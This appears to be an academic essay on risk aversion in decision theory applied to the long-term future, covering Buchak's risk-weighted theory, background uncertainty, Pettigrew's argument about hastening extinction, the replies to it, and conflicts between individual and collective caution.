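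They are right about most curves, but their stated reason, that strictly concave functions are approximately linear over small changes, needs a qualification. The function v(x) = 1 − e⁻ˣ, with x in reachable universes, is smooth, strictly concave and bounded. Adding a known background B multiplies every difference in value by e⁻ᴮ, so no ranking changes, and the certainty equivalent of the coin-flip is 38% however large B is. The linear approximation works only if the stake is small compared with the distance over which the curve bends, and a large background doesn't guarantee that. Still, it would be an odd coincidence if the curve for the value of everything that exists bent on the scale of the part we can reach.

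### A background of uncertain size

Buchak's cautious chooser responds differently. With linear value and r(p) = p², she in effect values a gamble at the average of the worse of two independent plays. For the coin-flip, the worse play wins only if both do, which has a probability of a quarter, so she values the gamble at a quarter of the prize. A known background raises both plays by the same amount, so her certainty equivalent for the gamble is still a quarter of the prize.

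Uncertainty about the rest of the future can change whether a planner accepts a gamble. In *Longtermism and social risk-taking*, Stefánsson considers a planner with this risk function who is offered an even gamble between losing 1 unit of wellbeing and gaining 2. Alone, the gamble scores −0.25, so she refuses. If she is sure that total wellbeing will otherwise be 100, she still refuses, because the gamble would lower the score from 100 to 99.75. He then makes that total uncertain, with a 50% chance of 100, a 20% chance each of 0 and 200, and a 5% chance each of −5 and 205. The future now scores 62.03 without the gamble and 62.27 with it, so she accepts. Stefánsson says earlier work by Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg inspired the example.

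In his example the gamble adds about 0.25, half of its expected gain of 0.5, so a good deal of caution remains. That is because his background can take only five values, most of them far apart. A smoothly spread background removes more. If the background is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and W reachable universes, and W is at least 1, the coin-flip for everything adds

½ − 1/(4W) + 1/(12W²)

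The table gives the certainty equivalents for both kinds of caution.

| Background, in reachable universes | Square-root value, background known | Squared risk function, background known | Squared risk function, background anywhere from 0 to this amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 1 | 45.7% | 25% | 33.3% |
| 10 | 49.4% | 25% | 47.6% |
| 100 | 49.94% | 25% | 49.75% |

A short derivation shows why this works for other smooth risk functions too. Let S(t) be the probability that the background is at least t, and f(t) its probability density. Up to a constant, the chooser's score is the area under r(S(t)). A small independent gamble with average m raises S(t) by about m·f(t), and so raises the score by

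m ∫ r′(S(t)) f(t) dt = m[r(1) − r(0)] = m

To first order, the gamble adds exactly its average, however cautious she is. The remaining penalty is about half the gamble's variance times ∫ r″(S) f² dt, which shrinks as the background spreads out. When the coin was the only uncertainty, losing the toss gave her the worst outcome, where her caution counts most. Now the background mostly determines how good the total is, and at any given total she is about as likely to have won the toss as lost it. This approximation doesn't apply to someone who looks only at the worst case, because her risk function isn't smooth. She takes the sure share whatever the background.

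A stronger result doesn't depend on any particular theory of caution. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of total value, and a higher chance of reaching some. Wilkinson's *Can risk aversion survive the long run?* cites Christian Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* (2020) for the finding that the option with the higher expected value eventually dominates as background uncertainty grows. Any plausible decision theory then favours that option.

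For instance, suppose the background's probability density falls exponentially on both sides of a central value, by a factor of e (about 2.7) for every 13 reachable universes. A 51% chance of everything then dominates a guaranteed half. This result requires thick tails. With a bell curve of any width, the gamble doesn't dominate, because the chance of losing it makes the very worst totals more likely. Thick tails seem plausible, since nobody knows to within many orders of magnitude how many civilisations exist, or whether life in them is good. At exactly even odds, dominance can't settle the choice, because a dominating option must have a higher average, and cautious choosers still slightly prefer the guaranteed half.

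### When the background and the gamble share a cause

These results assume that the coin and the background are independent. That assumption can fail even though nothing we do will ever affect most of the universe, because causally isolated things can still depend on the same unknown fact. Suppose the gamble succeeds only if minds running on computers can be conscious. That fact would also determine how much value there is in distant civilisations made up of such minds.

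Let the background be W if the gamble wins and 0 if it loses. The chooser with the squared risk function values the gamble at (W + 1)/4 in total and a sure share c at c + W/4, so her certainty equivalent is again a quarter, however large W is. The square-root chooser becomes far more cautious than she was with no background. If W is 100, she would give up the coin-flip for a guaranteed quarter of one percent, because she wins the flip only when the background value is already large and gets nothing when there is none.

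If the gamble instead wins exactly when the background is bad, it works like insurance. If W is at least 1, the coin-flip is worth three quarters of the universe to the chooser with the squared risk function, which is more than its average value. The argument for boldness therefore covers gambles that depend on local luck, such as which of two rival groups wins, but not gambles on consciousness, what is good, or how civilisations like ours tend to develop. Many of the uncertainties about the long-term future are of this second sort.

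### Judging only the difference one makes

A chooser can avoid these effects by ignoring the background and applying her risk aversion only to the difference she makes. Her certainty equivalent then stays at a quarter in a universe of any size. Many people seem to think this way when they give to charity.

Hilary Greaves, Teruji Thomas, Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill criticise this attitude in *On the Desire to Make a Difference* (2024). Their main objection, which also applies to ceilings on the difference humanity makes, is that the attitude can lead someone to choose a stochastically dominated option. For example, suppose a fair coin will be tossed. If the chooser does nothing, the world will contain 0 units of good on heads and 10 on tails. If she intervenes, it will contain 11 on heads and 1 on tails. Intervening turns an even chance of 0 or 10 into an even chance of 1 or 11,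 which is plainly better. But the difference she makes is +11 on heads and −9 on tails. With the squared risk function, intervening scores −9 + ¼ × 20 = −4, while doing nothing scores 0, so she does nothing.

The other objection is that cautious difference-makers can collectively defeat their own aims. If 100 of them are each offered Stefánsson's gamble on other people's wellbeing, with independent results, each refuses because her own gamble scores −0.25. If they all accepted, the expected gain would be 50 units, with only a 0.04% chance of an overall loss.

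A defender could say that people are responsible for the harm they cause in a way that they aren't responsible for how the world would have gone without them. In the coin case, intervening might lose 9 units, and she would have caused that loss. This may be a reason not to intervene, but it concerns her responsibility and doesn't show that the world is better if she holds back.

Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* models charitable spending on the prevention of existential catastrophes, global health and animal welfare under several kinds of caution. For caution about outcomes, it applies Buchak's formula to eight possible states of the world, which differ in whether the future's value is lost, whether egg-laying hens are sentient and suffering, and whether shrimp are. In this model, if the effects of catastrophe prevention last between 10,000 and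 100,000 years, prevention is between 5 and about 100 times as cost-effective as the next-best options, for both expected-value maximisers and users of Buchak's formula. If the effects last only 100 to 1,000 years, it is about as cost-effective as campaigns to get companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens.

In these models, risk aversion about outcomes doesn't count against preventing catastrophes, because prevention helps in states that would otherwise be among the worst. Insurance appeals to cautious people for much the same reason. Risk aversion also favors helping hens, because their suffering probably exists already and the formula gives extra weight to the states that contain it.

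Caution about difference-making has nearly the opposite effect. Even a little makes the riskier catastrophe projects worse than doing nothing, because they will most likely achieve nothing and might do harm. Rethink Priorities illustrates the threshold with a choice between saving 10 people for certain and a chance of saving 1,000. A risk-neutral person would want at least a 1% chance. Someone who wants at least 3% would, on the main difference-making model, fund none of the catastrophe projects. That is mild caution, since someone using the squared risk function would want at least 10%. The more cautious donor would instead fund the hen campaigns, which avert more than ten times as much suffering per dollar as the Against Malaria Foundation at almost every level of caution tested.

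Spending can also shift within a single cause. A campaign for road safety laws with about a 24% chance of success is roughly as cost-effective in expectation as malaria prevention, but a low to moderate aversion to risk in the difference one makes cuts the campaign's relative value by at least half.

Rethink Priorities describes the models as works in progress, and the figures depend on very uncertain inputs, such as how much a hen can suffer compared with a human. The results also depend on what counts as making a difference. The 3% threshold assumes that a project achieves something only if it prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. If lowering the probability of catastrophe counts as an achievement in itself, projects with a good chance of having an effect and little chance of backfiring fare well.

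### Many gambles or one

Repetition can also lead a cautious person to accept gambles she would refuse singly. Stefánsson's planner refuses one of her gambles or a bundle of two, but accepts a bundle of three independent ones, which scores 0.09. As the bundle grows, its average result gets closer to the expected value, so she has less reason for caution. The gambles must again be independent. If all three win or lose together, the bundle scores −0.75 and she refuses it.

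The number of repetitions needed before the risky option ranks higher depends on the gamble and the kind of risk aversion. Wilkinson compares curing one person of blindness for certain with a 1% chance of curing 101. With square-root utility, the safe option ranks higher until the choice has come up more than 2,540 times. For linear value and the squared risk function, he gives a figure of only 11, but this appears to be a mistake. By Buchak's formula, eleven of the risky donations score about 1.1, while eleven of the safe ones score 11, and the risky option doesn't rank higher until about 320,000 repetitions. His general theorem is unaffected, but this kind of risk aversion can require a very large number of repetitions.

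Gambles that come one at a time also pose a difficulty. A planner who would refuse the last gamble on its own can foresee this, so she has no reason to accept the one before it, and so on back to the first. To get the benefit of the bundle, she must commit to a policy and stick to it even when she would rather not. Stefánsson notes that governments make such commitments when they pass laws against interfering with central banks. The argument from background uncertainty avoids this problem because it concerns risks she faces whatever she chooses.

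The long-run argument applies poorly to a single gamble for the whole reachable universe. At exactly even odds, no finite number of repetitions would help, since Wilkinson shows that a cautious chooser still prefers the safe option when the two have equal expected values. At 51% odds repetition would help, but this gamble happens only once. Wilkinson also proves that a long enough series of different gambles can have the same effect. For any given series, though, some choices have stakes too high for the series to make a difference, and the cosmic choice is surely one of them. Suppose the chooser expects 10,000 later coin-flips, each for an entire galaxy. Their combined result has a standard deviation of 50 galaxies, while the present choice is for about 20 billion. Stefánsson gives another reason for excluding catastrophic gambles, which is that a loss may leave nobody able to take the later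 ones.

In a large universe, the gamble might still be repeated by other people. Wilkinson (2022), in *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?*, starts from evidential decision theory, on which a chooser judges each option by what she should expect to happen given that she takes it. A large universe probably contains many people very like her who face very similar choices. If she gambles, that is evidence that they gamble too, each with a separate coin. On this theory, she is in effect choosing for all of them at once. At 51% odds, about 14 such choosers, including her, would be enough to make gambling better by the square-root function. With the squared risk function, it would take about 800.

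Some distant agents may tend to do the opposite of what she does, but Wilkinson thinks it reasonable to assume that they are outnumbered. If there are infinitely many similar choosers, the option with the higher expected value is certain to turn out better overall, so no degree of risk aversion could justify refusing it. At even odds, his method for comparing infinite worlds ranks neither option above the other. The argument does not apply for causal decision theorists, who count only a choice's effects. It also assumes that the coins are independent, so it fails for gambles on a fact that is the same everywhere.

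### When the expected value does not exist

The case for boldness so far assumes that expected values exist. Wilkinson (2026), in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, argues that the expected value of the whole future may be undefined. The standard illustration is the Pasadena game, which is the St Petersburg game with different prizes. If the first heads comes on toss n, the player gains 2ⁿ/n when n is odd and loses 2ⁿ/n when n is even. Multiplying each gain or loss by its probability gives the terms of the series 1 − ½ + ⅓ − ¼ and so on. Added in that order, the terms have a sum that approaches about 0.69, but the same terms in a different order can approach any other total, so the game has no expected value.

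Wilkinson describes a more realistic case than the Pasadena game. A civilisation might spread into clusters so far apart that no disaster could reach them all. If each cluster is at least as likely to found another as to die out, the probability of an enormous future falls so slowly with its size that the good possibilities alone have infinite expected value. But life in those clusters might instead be bad on average, and these possibilities have infinitely negative expected value, so the total is undefined. If we give this model any probability above zero, no option has a defined expected value, even in a choice as minor as which breakfast cereal to eat. Wilkinson thinks we probably don't know that such growth is impossible.

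One way out is to give up risk neutrality. If the utility of a gain is its square root, and the utility of a loss is minus the square root of its size, the Pasadena game has an expected utility of about 0.48, whatever the order of its terms. Wilkinson presented this as a surprising argument for risk aversion in the 2022 working-paper version of *The unexpected value of the future*. The 2026 version refers to risk sensitivity, which is more accurate, because a chooser with this function is risk-averse about gains but risk-seeking about losses. She would rather take an even chance of losing 100 or nothing than lose 50 for certain. A function that is concave throughout would not solve the problem, because large losses would count at least in proportion to their size, and the bad possibilities together would still be infinitely bad.

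Wilkinson prefers to extend expected value theory. His method cuts an equally small slice of probability off each end of the distribution, calculates the expected value of what remains, and then lets the slices shrink to nothing. It gives sensible answers in his test cases, but the version that handles all of them violates the independence axiom, which many people regard as the best reason to be risk-neutral. The method also implies that if the long-term future leans towards the good, any increase in the probability of reaching it, however slight, outweighs any finite benefit to people alive now.

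An undefined expected value may matter less than it seems to in the choice between a sure half and a gamble. Each option adds at most one reachable universe, which is a finite amount, and the thick tails that make the expected value undefined are the kind that stochastic dominance requires. With a wide enough spread, a 51% chance of everything would stochastically dominate the guaranteed half, even though neither has an expected value. But this works only if the uncertainty is about things the choice cannot affect. In Wilkinson's model, much of it is about humanity's own future, which a losing gamble could end.

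## Human extinction or an uncertain long future

In most of the choices so far, the worst outcome was an empty universe. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues that an empty future can be the safe option for a cautious person. A long future might be wonderful or full of misery, and work that makes one more likely usually raises the chance of both outcomes. On this argument, someone who dislikes risk enough should prefer to hasten human extinction.

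Pettigrew's target is longtermism, the view that the most urgent global priorities are to ensure that humanity has a long future and to make that future good. He set out the first version of his argument in January 2022, in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*. He changed the numbers that August in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, and published the argument under that title in *The Monist* in 2024.

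### Two charities and four futures

A donor can do nothing or give to one of two imaginary charities. The Happy Future Fund tries to prevent extinction, and the Quiet End Foundation works towards a peaceful, painless end to humanity. The donor takes the linear view and measures value as total human happiness minus suffering. One unit of value is one year of an extraordinarily happy life.

Pettigrew's August model has four possible futures. In the best, ten billion people at a time live superb lives for a billion years. In the worst, the same number live for just as long in constant pain, perhaps enslaved by a small oligarchy. In the third, humanity dies out within a century. The fourth covers middling futures, which are either long and mediocre or happier but shorter. The table shows what each contributes if the donor does nothing, first by expected utility and then by Buchak's risk-weighted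 formula with r(p) = p^1.5.

| Future | Value | Probability | Contribution to expected utility | Risk-weighted contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 10¹⁴ | 3.2 × 10¹¹ |
| Middling | 10¹¹ | about 99% | 9.9 × 10¹⁰ | 9.9 × 10¹⁰ |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | 100 | 150 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | −10¹² | −1.5 × 10¹² |
| Total | | | 9.9 × 10¹³ | −1.1 × 10¹² |

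The Happy Future Fund lowers the probability of extinction by one in 100,000, and the Quiet End Foundation raises it by the same amount. (Pettigrew writes "one in ten thousand", but his formulas use 10⁻⁵.) The probabilities of the other three futures rise or fall in proportion. The Happy Future Fund therefore makes long misery slightly more likely, but it adds a hundred times as much probability to the long happy future.

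A donation to the Happy Future Fund raises expected utility by about a billion units, and one to the Quiet End Foundation lowers it by about a billion. For comparison, Pettigrew estimates that saving a hundred young children would add around seven thousand years of life, most of them less happy than the years in the best future he considers.

The risk-weighted formula reverses the ranking. It cuts the weight of the long happy future to about 1/300 of its probability and raises the weight of a long miserable future by half. Donating to the Happy Future Fund lowers the score by about 9 million units, while donating to the Quiet End Foundation raises it by about the same amount.

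To find where the ranking flips, let r(p) = pᵏ, so that a larger k means more caution. For small donations, the Happy Future Fund comes first whenever this sum is positive:

10¹⁹ × (10⁻⁵)ᵏ + 10¹¹ × 0.99ᵏ − 10¹⁹ × 10⁻⁷

The terms stand for the happy, middling and miserable futures. The sum reaches zero at k ≈ 1.41, and above that the Quiet End Foundation ranks first. Without the middling future, the crossing point would be exactly 1.4, because (10⁻⁵)^1.4 = 10⁻⁷. Pettigrew states his result for exponents above 1.5, which he considers moderate caution. On the linear view, someone with k = 1.41 would accept a guaranteed 38% of the reachable universe instead of a coin flip for all of it, which makes her less risk-averse than someone with the squared risk function.

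### Extinction as the safe option

Certain extinction, like the guaranteed half of the universe earlier, is a middling outcome that would remove the spread between the extremes. But the guaranteed half was worth a lot in itself, while extinction is worth almost nothing, so the cautious donor would choose it only because it rules out something far worse than nothing. At k = 1.5 the status quo scores −1.1 × 10¹², so she would prefer certain extinction to leaving things as they are.

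Neither charity guarantees an outcome, however, so when k is between about 1.38 and 1.41, the donor would still give to the Happy Future Fund even though she would prefer certain extinction to the status quo. For her, the loss of a happy future from a small increase in the chance of extinction outweighs the misery it prevents, and only a large increase would be worthwhile.

Rethink Priorities found that the same kind of caution supports preventing catastrophes, because it counted the loss of the future among the worst outcomes in its model. Pettigrew's model includes an even worse outcome, so whether caution favours survival depends heavily on how likely and how bad that outcome is.

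### What the result depends on

The next table varies the chance of long misery and keeps Pettigrew's other numbers fixed. Making misery ten times worse has the same effect as making it ten times more likely.

| Chance of long misery | Exponent at which the ranking flips | Guaranteed share accepted for a coin-flip at that exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 1.20 | 44% |
| 1 in 10 million | 1.41 | 38% |
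| 1 in 50 million | 1.60 | 33% |
| 1 in 100 million | 1.94 | 26% |
| 1 in 1 billion | about 230 | practically 0% |

If long misery were about a hundred times as bad as the long happy future is good, even a risk-neutral donor would choose the Quiet End Foundation. But once the chance of misery falls a little below one in 100 million, no plausible amount of caution would lead a donor to choose it. A very cautious donor gives the happy future negligible weight, but the middling future is still very likely and better than extinction.

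The value of the middling future therefore matters a great deal, but Pettigrew does not vary it in his tests. He sets it at 10¹¹ units, as much as ten billion people would get from a decade of superb life. If the middling future lasts the full billion years, an average year of life in it is worth a hundred-millionth of a year in the best future. That seems far too low for merely mediocre lives. If the middling future were worth seven decades of superb life, a donor with k = 1.5 would again choose the Happy Future Fund. If it were worth a little over a century, a donor with any reasonable degree of caution would do the same.

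The January version valued the middling future at 10¹³, a hundred times more. The Quiet End Foundation still ranked first at k = 1.5, with a score of 9.983 trillion against 9.980 trillion for doing nothing and 9.979 trillion for the Happy Future Fund. But the ranking depended on the strange assumption that the Quiet End Foundation reduced the probabilities of the happy, middling and miserable futures by equal amounts, although the middling one was almost certain and the miserable one had a chance of one in a billion. A donation that raised the chance of extinction by six in ten billion therefore cut the chance of misery by a fifth. With proportional changes, as in the August model, the Happy Future Fund would rank first on the January numbers.

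Pettigrew tests several other changes and finds that, for k of at least 1.5, the result holds whatever the prior chance of extinction, and whether a donation changes that chance by a lot or a little. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the size of a small donation's effect multiplies every term in the sum by the same factor and so can't change the sign.

The result is more fragile if the best future contains goods, such as art and science, that have no equally bad counterpart in the worst. Pettigrew says that to restore the case for the Happy Future Fund, such goods would have to multiply the value of the long happy future by more than 2.5 at k = 1.5, and by more than 8 at k = 1.6. (The model's numbers give about 2.9 and 9.) He doubts that the mere existence of intelligent beings is one of these goods, arguing that people value humanity for what it might do, and that in the miserable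 future it does none of those things.

### Caution on behalf of other people

So far the argument applies only to cautious donors. Pettigrew next argues that morality requires everyone to choose cautiously here, because the decision affects other people.

He starts from what Buchak calls the Risk Principle. It says that when you choose for someone whose attitude to risk you know, you should use that attitude, and when you don't know it, you should assume the most cautious attitude "within reason". Buchak counts some attitudes as unreasonable even though they are coherent, so the rule doesn't require infinite caution. Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, reports her rough limit as caring five times as much about the worse half of the outcomes as about the better half. This makes r(½) equal to one sixth, which corresponds to an exponent of about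 2.6 in Pettigrew's model, far above the 1.41 at which the ranking reverses. Because nobody knows the risk attitudes of future people, Buchak concludes that decisions which mainly affect them, such as those on climate policy, should be very cautious.

She defends the default by comparing risk with taste. If most people prefer chocolate ice cream, that is a reason to buy chocolate for an acquaintance, even if a sizeable minority prefer vanilla. But if a sizeable minority would refuse a risk, the majority's willingness to take it isn't a good enough reason to impose it on the acquaintance. She thinks caution is a natural default for risk, whereas ice cream has no default flavour.

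Pettigrew agrees with part of this. He describes eight hikers roped together below a dangerous stretch of mountain, where a fall would badly injure them all. The leader must decide whether to continue without consulting the others. All eight agree on how good it would be to reach the summit and how bad it would be to be injured, but five would take the risk and three would not. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, which suggests that cautious people's preferences should get more weight than their numbers alone would give them.

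However, he thinks Buchak's rule goes too far. It would forbid a risk even if the chance that the person affected would object were only one in a million. If extended to groups, it would let the most cautious reasonable citizen veto nuclear power. It would also forbid choosing a holiday that might be good or wonderful over one certain to be very good, even though nobody could come to harm.

Pettigrew's amended principle covers only choices that might harm someone. When choosing for one person, you combine all the attitudes to risk she might have according to their likelihood, with extra weight for the cautious ones. For a group, you combine the members' attitudes, again with extra weight for the cautious ones. If you don't know who the group will be, you do this for each possible population and then combine the results in the same way. Most people today seem averse to risk, and Pettigrew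 expects future people to be too. He concludes that the combined attitude may well be so cautious that even a bold donor would have to support the Quiet End Foundation.

That conclusion depends on how one combines people's attitudes to risk. Pettigrew leaves the method open but suggests, as an illustration, a weighted average of everyone's risk functions. Suppose some people are risk-neutral and the rest have the squared risk function. The first group gives a one-in-100,000 chance its full weight and the second gives it almost none, so the average depends almost entirely on the first. If risk-neutral people hold more than about 2% of the total weight, the Happy Future Fund comes first. It would be enough for about 15% of the population to be risk-neutral, even if each cautious person counted ten times as much as a risk-neutral one. Averaging the exponents instead would help the cautious,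 who would then need just over 41% of the weight to prevail. Pettigrew gives no reason to prefer one method over another, and the amended principle doesn't settle the question until one is chosen.

Pettigrew doesn't recommend acting on either argument. He ends the January report hopeful that there is a mistake somewhere but unable to find it, and in August he says he doesn't know what to conclude. He presents the published version as a challenge to longtermism rather than a case for hastening extinction. One might respond by giving up the linear view, Buchak's theory, or the assumption that the right act depends only on the value of its possible outcomes.

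### Whether other people's caution should count

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, reply to each step. They begin by asking why a donor should adopt anyone else's attitude to risk. Buchak treats that attitude as a person's own judgement about how to pursue her goals, rather than as part of what is good for her. A lawyer or an elected representative may have to follow such judgements, but it is unclear why a donor should. If risk attitudes are instead part of people's interests, respecting everyone's interests can conflict with treating people impartially.

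They also see no principled reason to give cautious people extra weight, since someone can complain that you took too little risk on her behalf as well as too much. A more even-handed rule would average all reasonable attitudes to risk, or rank one option above another only if it came out better under every reasonable attitude.

Pettigrew supports the asymmetry mostly with the case of the hikers, for which Kowalczyk and Venkatesh have a simpler explanation. The leader may have a duty not to expose people to serious harm without their consent. This also explains why a surgeon may perform a risky but beneficial operation on a patient who has agreed to it, even if the surgeon doesn't know the patient's general attitude to risk. It would also explain why you may give someone a raffle ticket instead of its value in cash, since nobody gets hurt. Pettigrew needs a special exemption for harmless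 choices to reach the same conclusion about the ticket.

This explanation weakens the evidence for the amended principle. It doesn't entirely remove the worry about the long future, since people born into misery wouldn't have consented either. But a duty not to impose harm would need its own account of how to weigh tiny risks to people who don't yet exist, and it wouldn't automatically lead to Buchak's formula.

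### When the choice decides who exists

The philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out that many policies affect who will exist as well as how well off people are. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh argue that this makes it unworkable to follow the risk attitudes of the people affected. In one of their examples, you can have a child in your turbulent twenties who is equally likely to be very happy or very unhappy, and who will grow up cautious. Or you can have a different child in your stable thirties who is certain to be fairly satisfied, and who will grow up bold. Either choice turns out to be wrong by the risk attitude of the child you have, because the first child's caution implies that you should have waited and the second child's boldness implies that you should have taken the gamble.

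One solution is to judge each option by the attitudes of the people who would exist if you took it. The paper's next example shows a problem with this. You will have a child with an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life, and you must decide where to live. Children grow up cautious about risk in the suburb and bold in the city, and life in the suburb is slightly better whether the child turns out happy or unhappy. A bold person finds the same gamble more attractive, so the proposed solution would lead you to choose the city, even though every outcome is slightly worse there.

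Pettigrew's partial answer is that if every population that might exist would reject a risk, you should reject it on their behalf. That would avoid the puzzle about the two children, because there the children disagree. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh doubt that every possible future population would be cautious, and note that even if they all were, differences in how cautious they were could bring the puzzles back. Pettigrew considers whether people in a long happy future would evolve to be bolder, since they would no longer face scarcity. He replies that the change would take a long time, and that the unlucky inhabitants of a miserable future should count for more anyway.

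The answer works if every possible population is cautious enough to reject the risk, but then the argument depends on a prediction about human psychology over a billion years. Mogensen also objects that a person who exists in only some of the possible futures has no overall prospect for anyone to assess by her standards. These objections seriously weaken the claim that everyone must choose cautiously, but they don't affect the narrower argument, which relies only on the donor's own caution.

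### Reducing misery without extinction

The narrower argument faces a more practical objection. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh suggest that even if avoiding long misery is the overriding priority, we could work directly on its possible causes, such as permanent totalitarianism, war or factory farming. Moving a given amount of probability from the miserable future to a better one is better than moving it to extinction, whatever one's attitude to risk.

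In Pettigrew's model, only about one in ten million of the surviving futures is miserable, so hastening extinction mostly prevents futures that are fine. At k = 1.5, raising the chance of extinction by one in 100,000 is worth no more than moving a probability of 6 in 10 trillion from the miserable future to the middling one, a shift about 17 million times smaller.

Pettigrew considers charities that improve the surviving futures as well as changing the chance of extinction, but he gives both charities the same improvement. In effect, each doubles the chance of a long happy future and divides the chance of misery by some number n. At k = 1.5, the Happy Future Fund overtakes the Quiet End Foundation at a very low n. At k = 1.7, the Quiet End Foundation ranks higher until n is nearly 5, and at k = 2 it still ranks higher when n is 9. The comparison leaves out a charity that works only on preventing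 misery, which a very cautious donor would most want.

Hastening extinction might also make misery more likely. Too many people want children for extinction to happen voluntarily. Les Knight, who founded the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, admits that success would require everyone to take part and no accidents. The remaining methods include runaway climate change, new weapons and dangerous artificial intelligence. A failed attempt could leave the survivors much worse off. In Pettigrew's model, raising the chance of long misery by less than one in a trillion would cancel the whole benefit.

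This is the strongest part of the reply, because it works even for someone who accepts Buchak's theory and is very cautious. But it is compatible with a weaker form of Pettigrew's conclusion. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh concede that earlier extinction might be better than later extinction if those were the only options. A very cautious donor could also have a reason not to support work that prevents extinction without improving the future.

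### Waiting, and the fate of other planets

Buchak's theory can also undermine the argument that even someone who wants humanity to end has reason to delay, since delay would allow time to learn more and perhaps to prevent misery elsewhere. In an example from Kowalczyk and Venkatesh, there is a 30% chance that all civilisations become dystopias and a 70% chance that they all become utopias. A utopia is worth 100, a dystopia −100 and an extinct planet 0. Humanity can die out now, without affecting a second planet, or it can wait. Waiting brings an even chance of technology that could prevent civilisation on the second planet, after which humanity would die out anyway.

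With the squared risk function, immediate extinction scores −2, because the function gives the dystopia a weight of 0.51 and the utopia 0.49. If humanity waits, the chances on the second planet are 15% dystopia, 50% extinction and 35% utopia. The weight of the dystopia falls to 0.2775, but the weight of the utopia falls further, to 0.1225, and the score drops to −15.5. The donor thinks civilisation is too risky for any planet, yet she would rather humanity died out at once than waited for a chance to prevent civilisation on a second planet. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh leave open whether this is reason enough to abandon Buchak's theory.

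The example assumes that every civilisation shares the same fate. If their fates are independent, uncertainty about other planets can remove most of the donor's caution, as it did with the coin-flip for the reachable universe. In Pettigrew's model, this requires the background value to have a smooth spread several times wider than 10¹⁹ units, the value of one long happy future on Earth. A donor who cared about the whole universe and was that uncertain about it would give to the Happy Future Fund even at k = 1.5. But if civilisations that last a long time tend to become miserable for the same reasons everywhere, she would still fear a long future.

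## Choosing for many people who dislike risk

Pettigrew's claim that everyone should choose cautiously relies on the risk attitudes of the people a choice affects. Following those attitudes is hard even with only two people who will both exist whatever happens.

### Ann and Bob

Suppose a planner can give Ann and Bob 30 units of welfare each, or toss a fair coin to decide which of them gets 100 units and which gets nothing. Both have Buchak's risk function r(p) = p², so each values the toss at 0.25 × 100 = 25 and prefers the certain 30.

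| | Total on heads | Total on tails | Value to Ann | Value to Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 each for certain | 30 + 30 = 60 | 30 + 30 = 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Coin-flip for 100 | 100 + 0 = 100 | 0 + 100 = 100 | 25 | 25 |

But the coin flip produces 100 units in total however the coin lands, while the certain option produces only 60. So if the planner chooses the certain option, as both people want, she is sure to produce less welfare.

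Ann and Bob don't disagree about anything. The conflict arises because both are cautious and each faces a risk that the planner doesn't, since one person's loss is always the other's gain. If they were risk-neutral, each would value the coin-flip at 50 and there would be no conflict. *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* (Nebel 2020) gives a very similar case, and in an online comment on Pettigrew's argument, Nebel points out that any shared attitude to risk other than neutrality is enough to cause the conflict.

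Diminishing value would not have the same effect. Suppose the numbers in the table are resources, and each person's welfare is the square root of their resources. Ann and Bob still prefer the certain option, which gives each of them a welfare of about 5.5, while the coin-flip gives each an expected welfare of 5. But now the planner agrees with them, because the certain option produces a total welfare of about 11 and the coin-flip always produces 10.

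With more people, caution about value itself can be far more wasteful. If a lottery gives one of n people a prize worth W, each values her chance at W/n², so each would accept slightly more than that for certain instead. These amounts add up to just over W/n. A million people with this risk function would therefore all swap the lottery for just over a millionth of its prize, divided equally among them.

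### Person by person or outcome by outcome

The planner can add up welfare in two orders. She can value each person's prospect by that person's own attitude to risk and then add the results, which favours the certain option by 60 to 50. Or she can add up everyone's welfare in each possible outcome and then combine the outcomes, using whatever attitude to risk she thinks appropriate. This favours the coin-flip by 100 to 60 whatever attitude she uses, because the total is 100 however the coin lands. Economists call the first approach ex ante, because people's situations are valued before the uncertainty is resolved, and the second ex post, because they are valued afterwards. For a fixed population of risk-neutral people who agree on the probabilities, both orders give the same totals.

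The person-by-person order fits the ex ante Pareto principle, under which a prospect is better if every affected person prefers it for their own sake. The outcome-by-outcome order fits statewise dominance, under which an option is better if it leads to a better outcome in every possible state of the world. The two principles conflict in Ann and Bob's case if total welfare determines how good an outcome is.

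An egalitarian might deny that 100 units for one person and none for the other is a good outcome. Buchak defends one such view, rank-weighted utilitarianism, which gives extra weight to whoever is worse off. If the worse-off person has a weight of three quarters and the better-off person one quarter, matching r(½) = ¼, the unequal outcome has a weighted average of 25. This is less than the certain 30, so the planner now agrees with Ann and Bob.

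Nebel shows that this agreement does not hold in other cases. Mogensen builds an especially clear example from the Allais choices. A planner draws one of 100 numbered tickets, and two people, Afryea and Beom-seok, receive prizes that depend on the number.

| | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option E | Afryea $1m, Beom-seok $0 | Afryea $5m, Beom-seok $1m | Afryea $0, Beom-seok $1m |
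| Option F | Afryea $1m, Beom-seok $0 | Afryea $1m, Beom-seok $5m | Afryea $1m, Beom-seok $0 |

Option F gives Afryea a certain million and Beom-seok a 10% chance of $5 million. If they have the usual Allais preferences, both prefer F to E. But whichever ticket comes up, E and F pay out the same two sums and differ only in who gets which. A planner who compares the options outcome by outcome and favours neither person must therefore be indifferent between them. This is true whatever she thinks about equality, so no theory of fair distribution will remove the conflict between her indifference and their shared preference.

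Buchak supports her view of distribution by asking what someone would choose behind a veil of ignorance, with an equal chance of being each person, but this doesn't help either. In another of Nebel's cases, a coin flip decides which of two people gets 52 units and which gets 24. The alternative gives one of them 32 for certain and the other an even chance of 24 or 56. With the squared risk function, each person values the coin flip at 31 and the alternative at 32. An observer behind the veil values the coin flip at 31 and the alternative at 30, so she would choose the option that both people value less.

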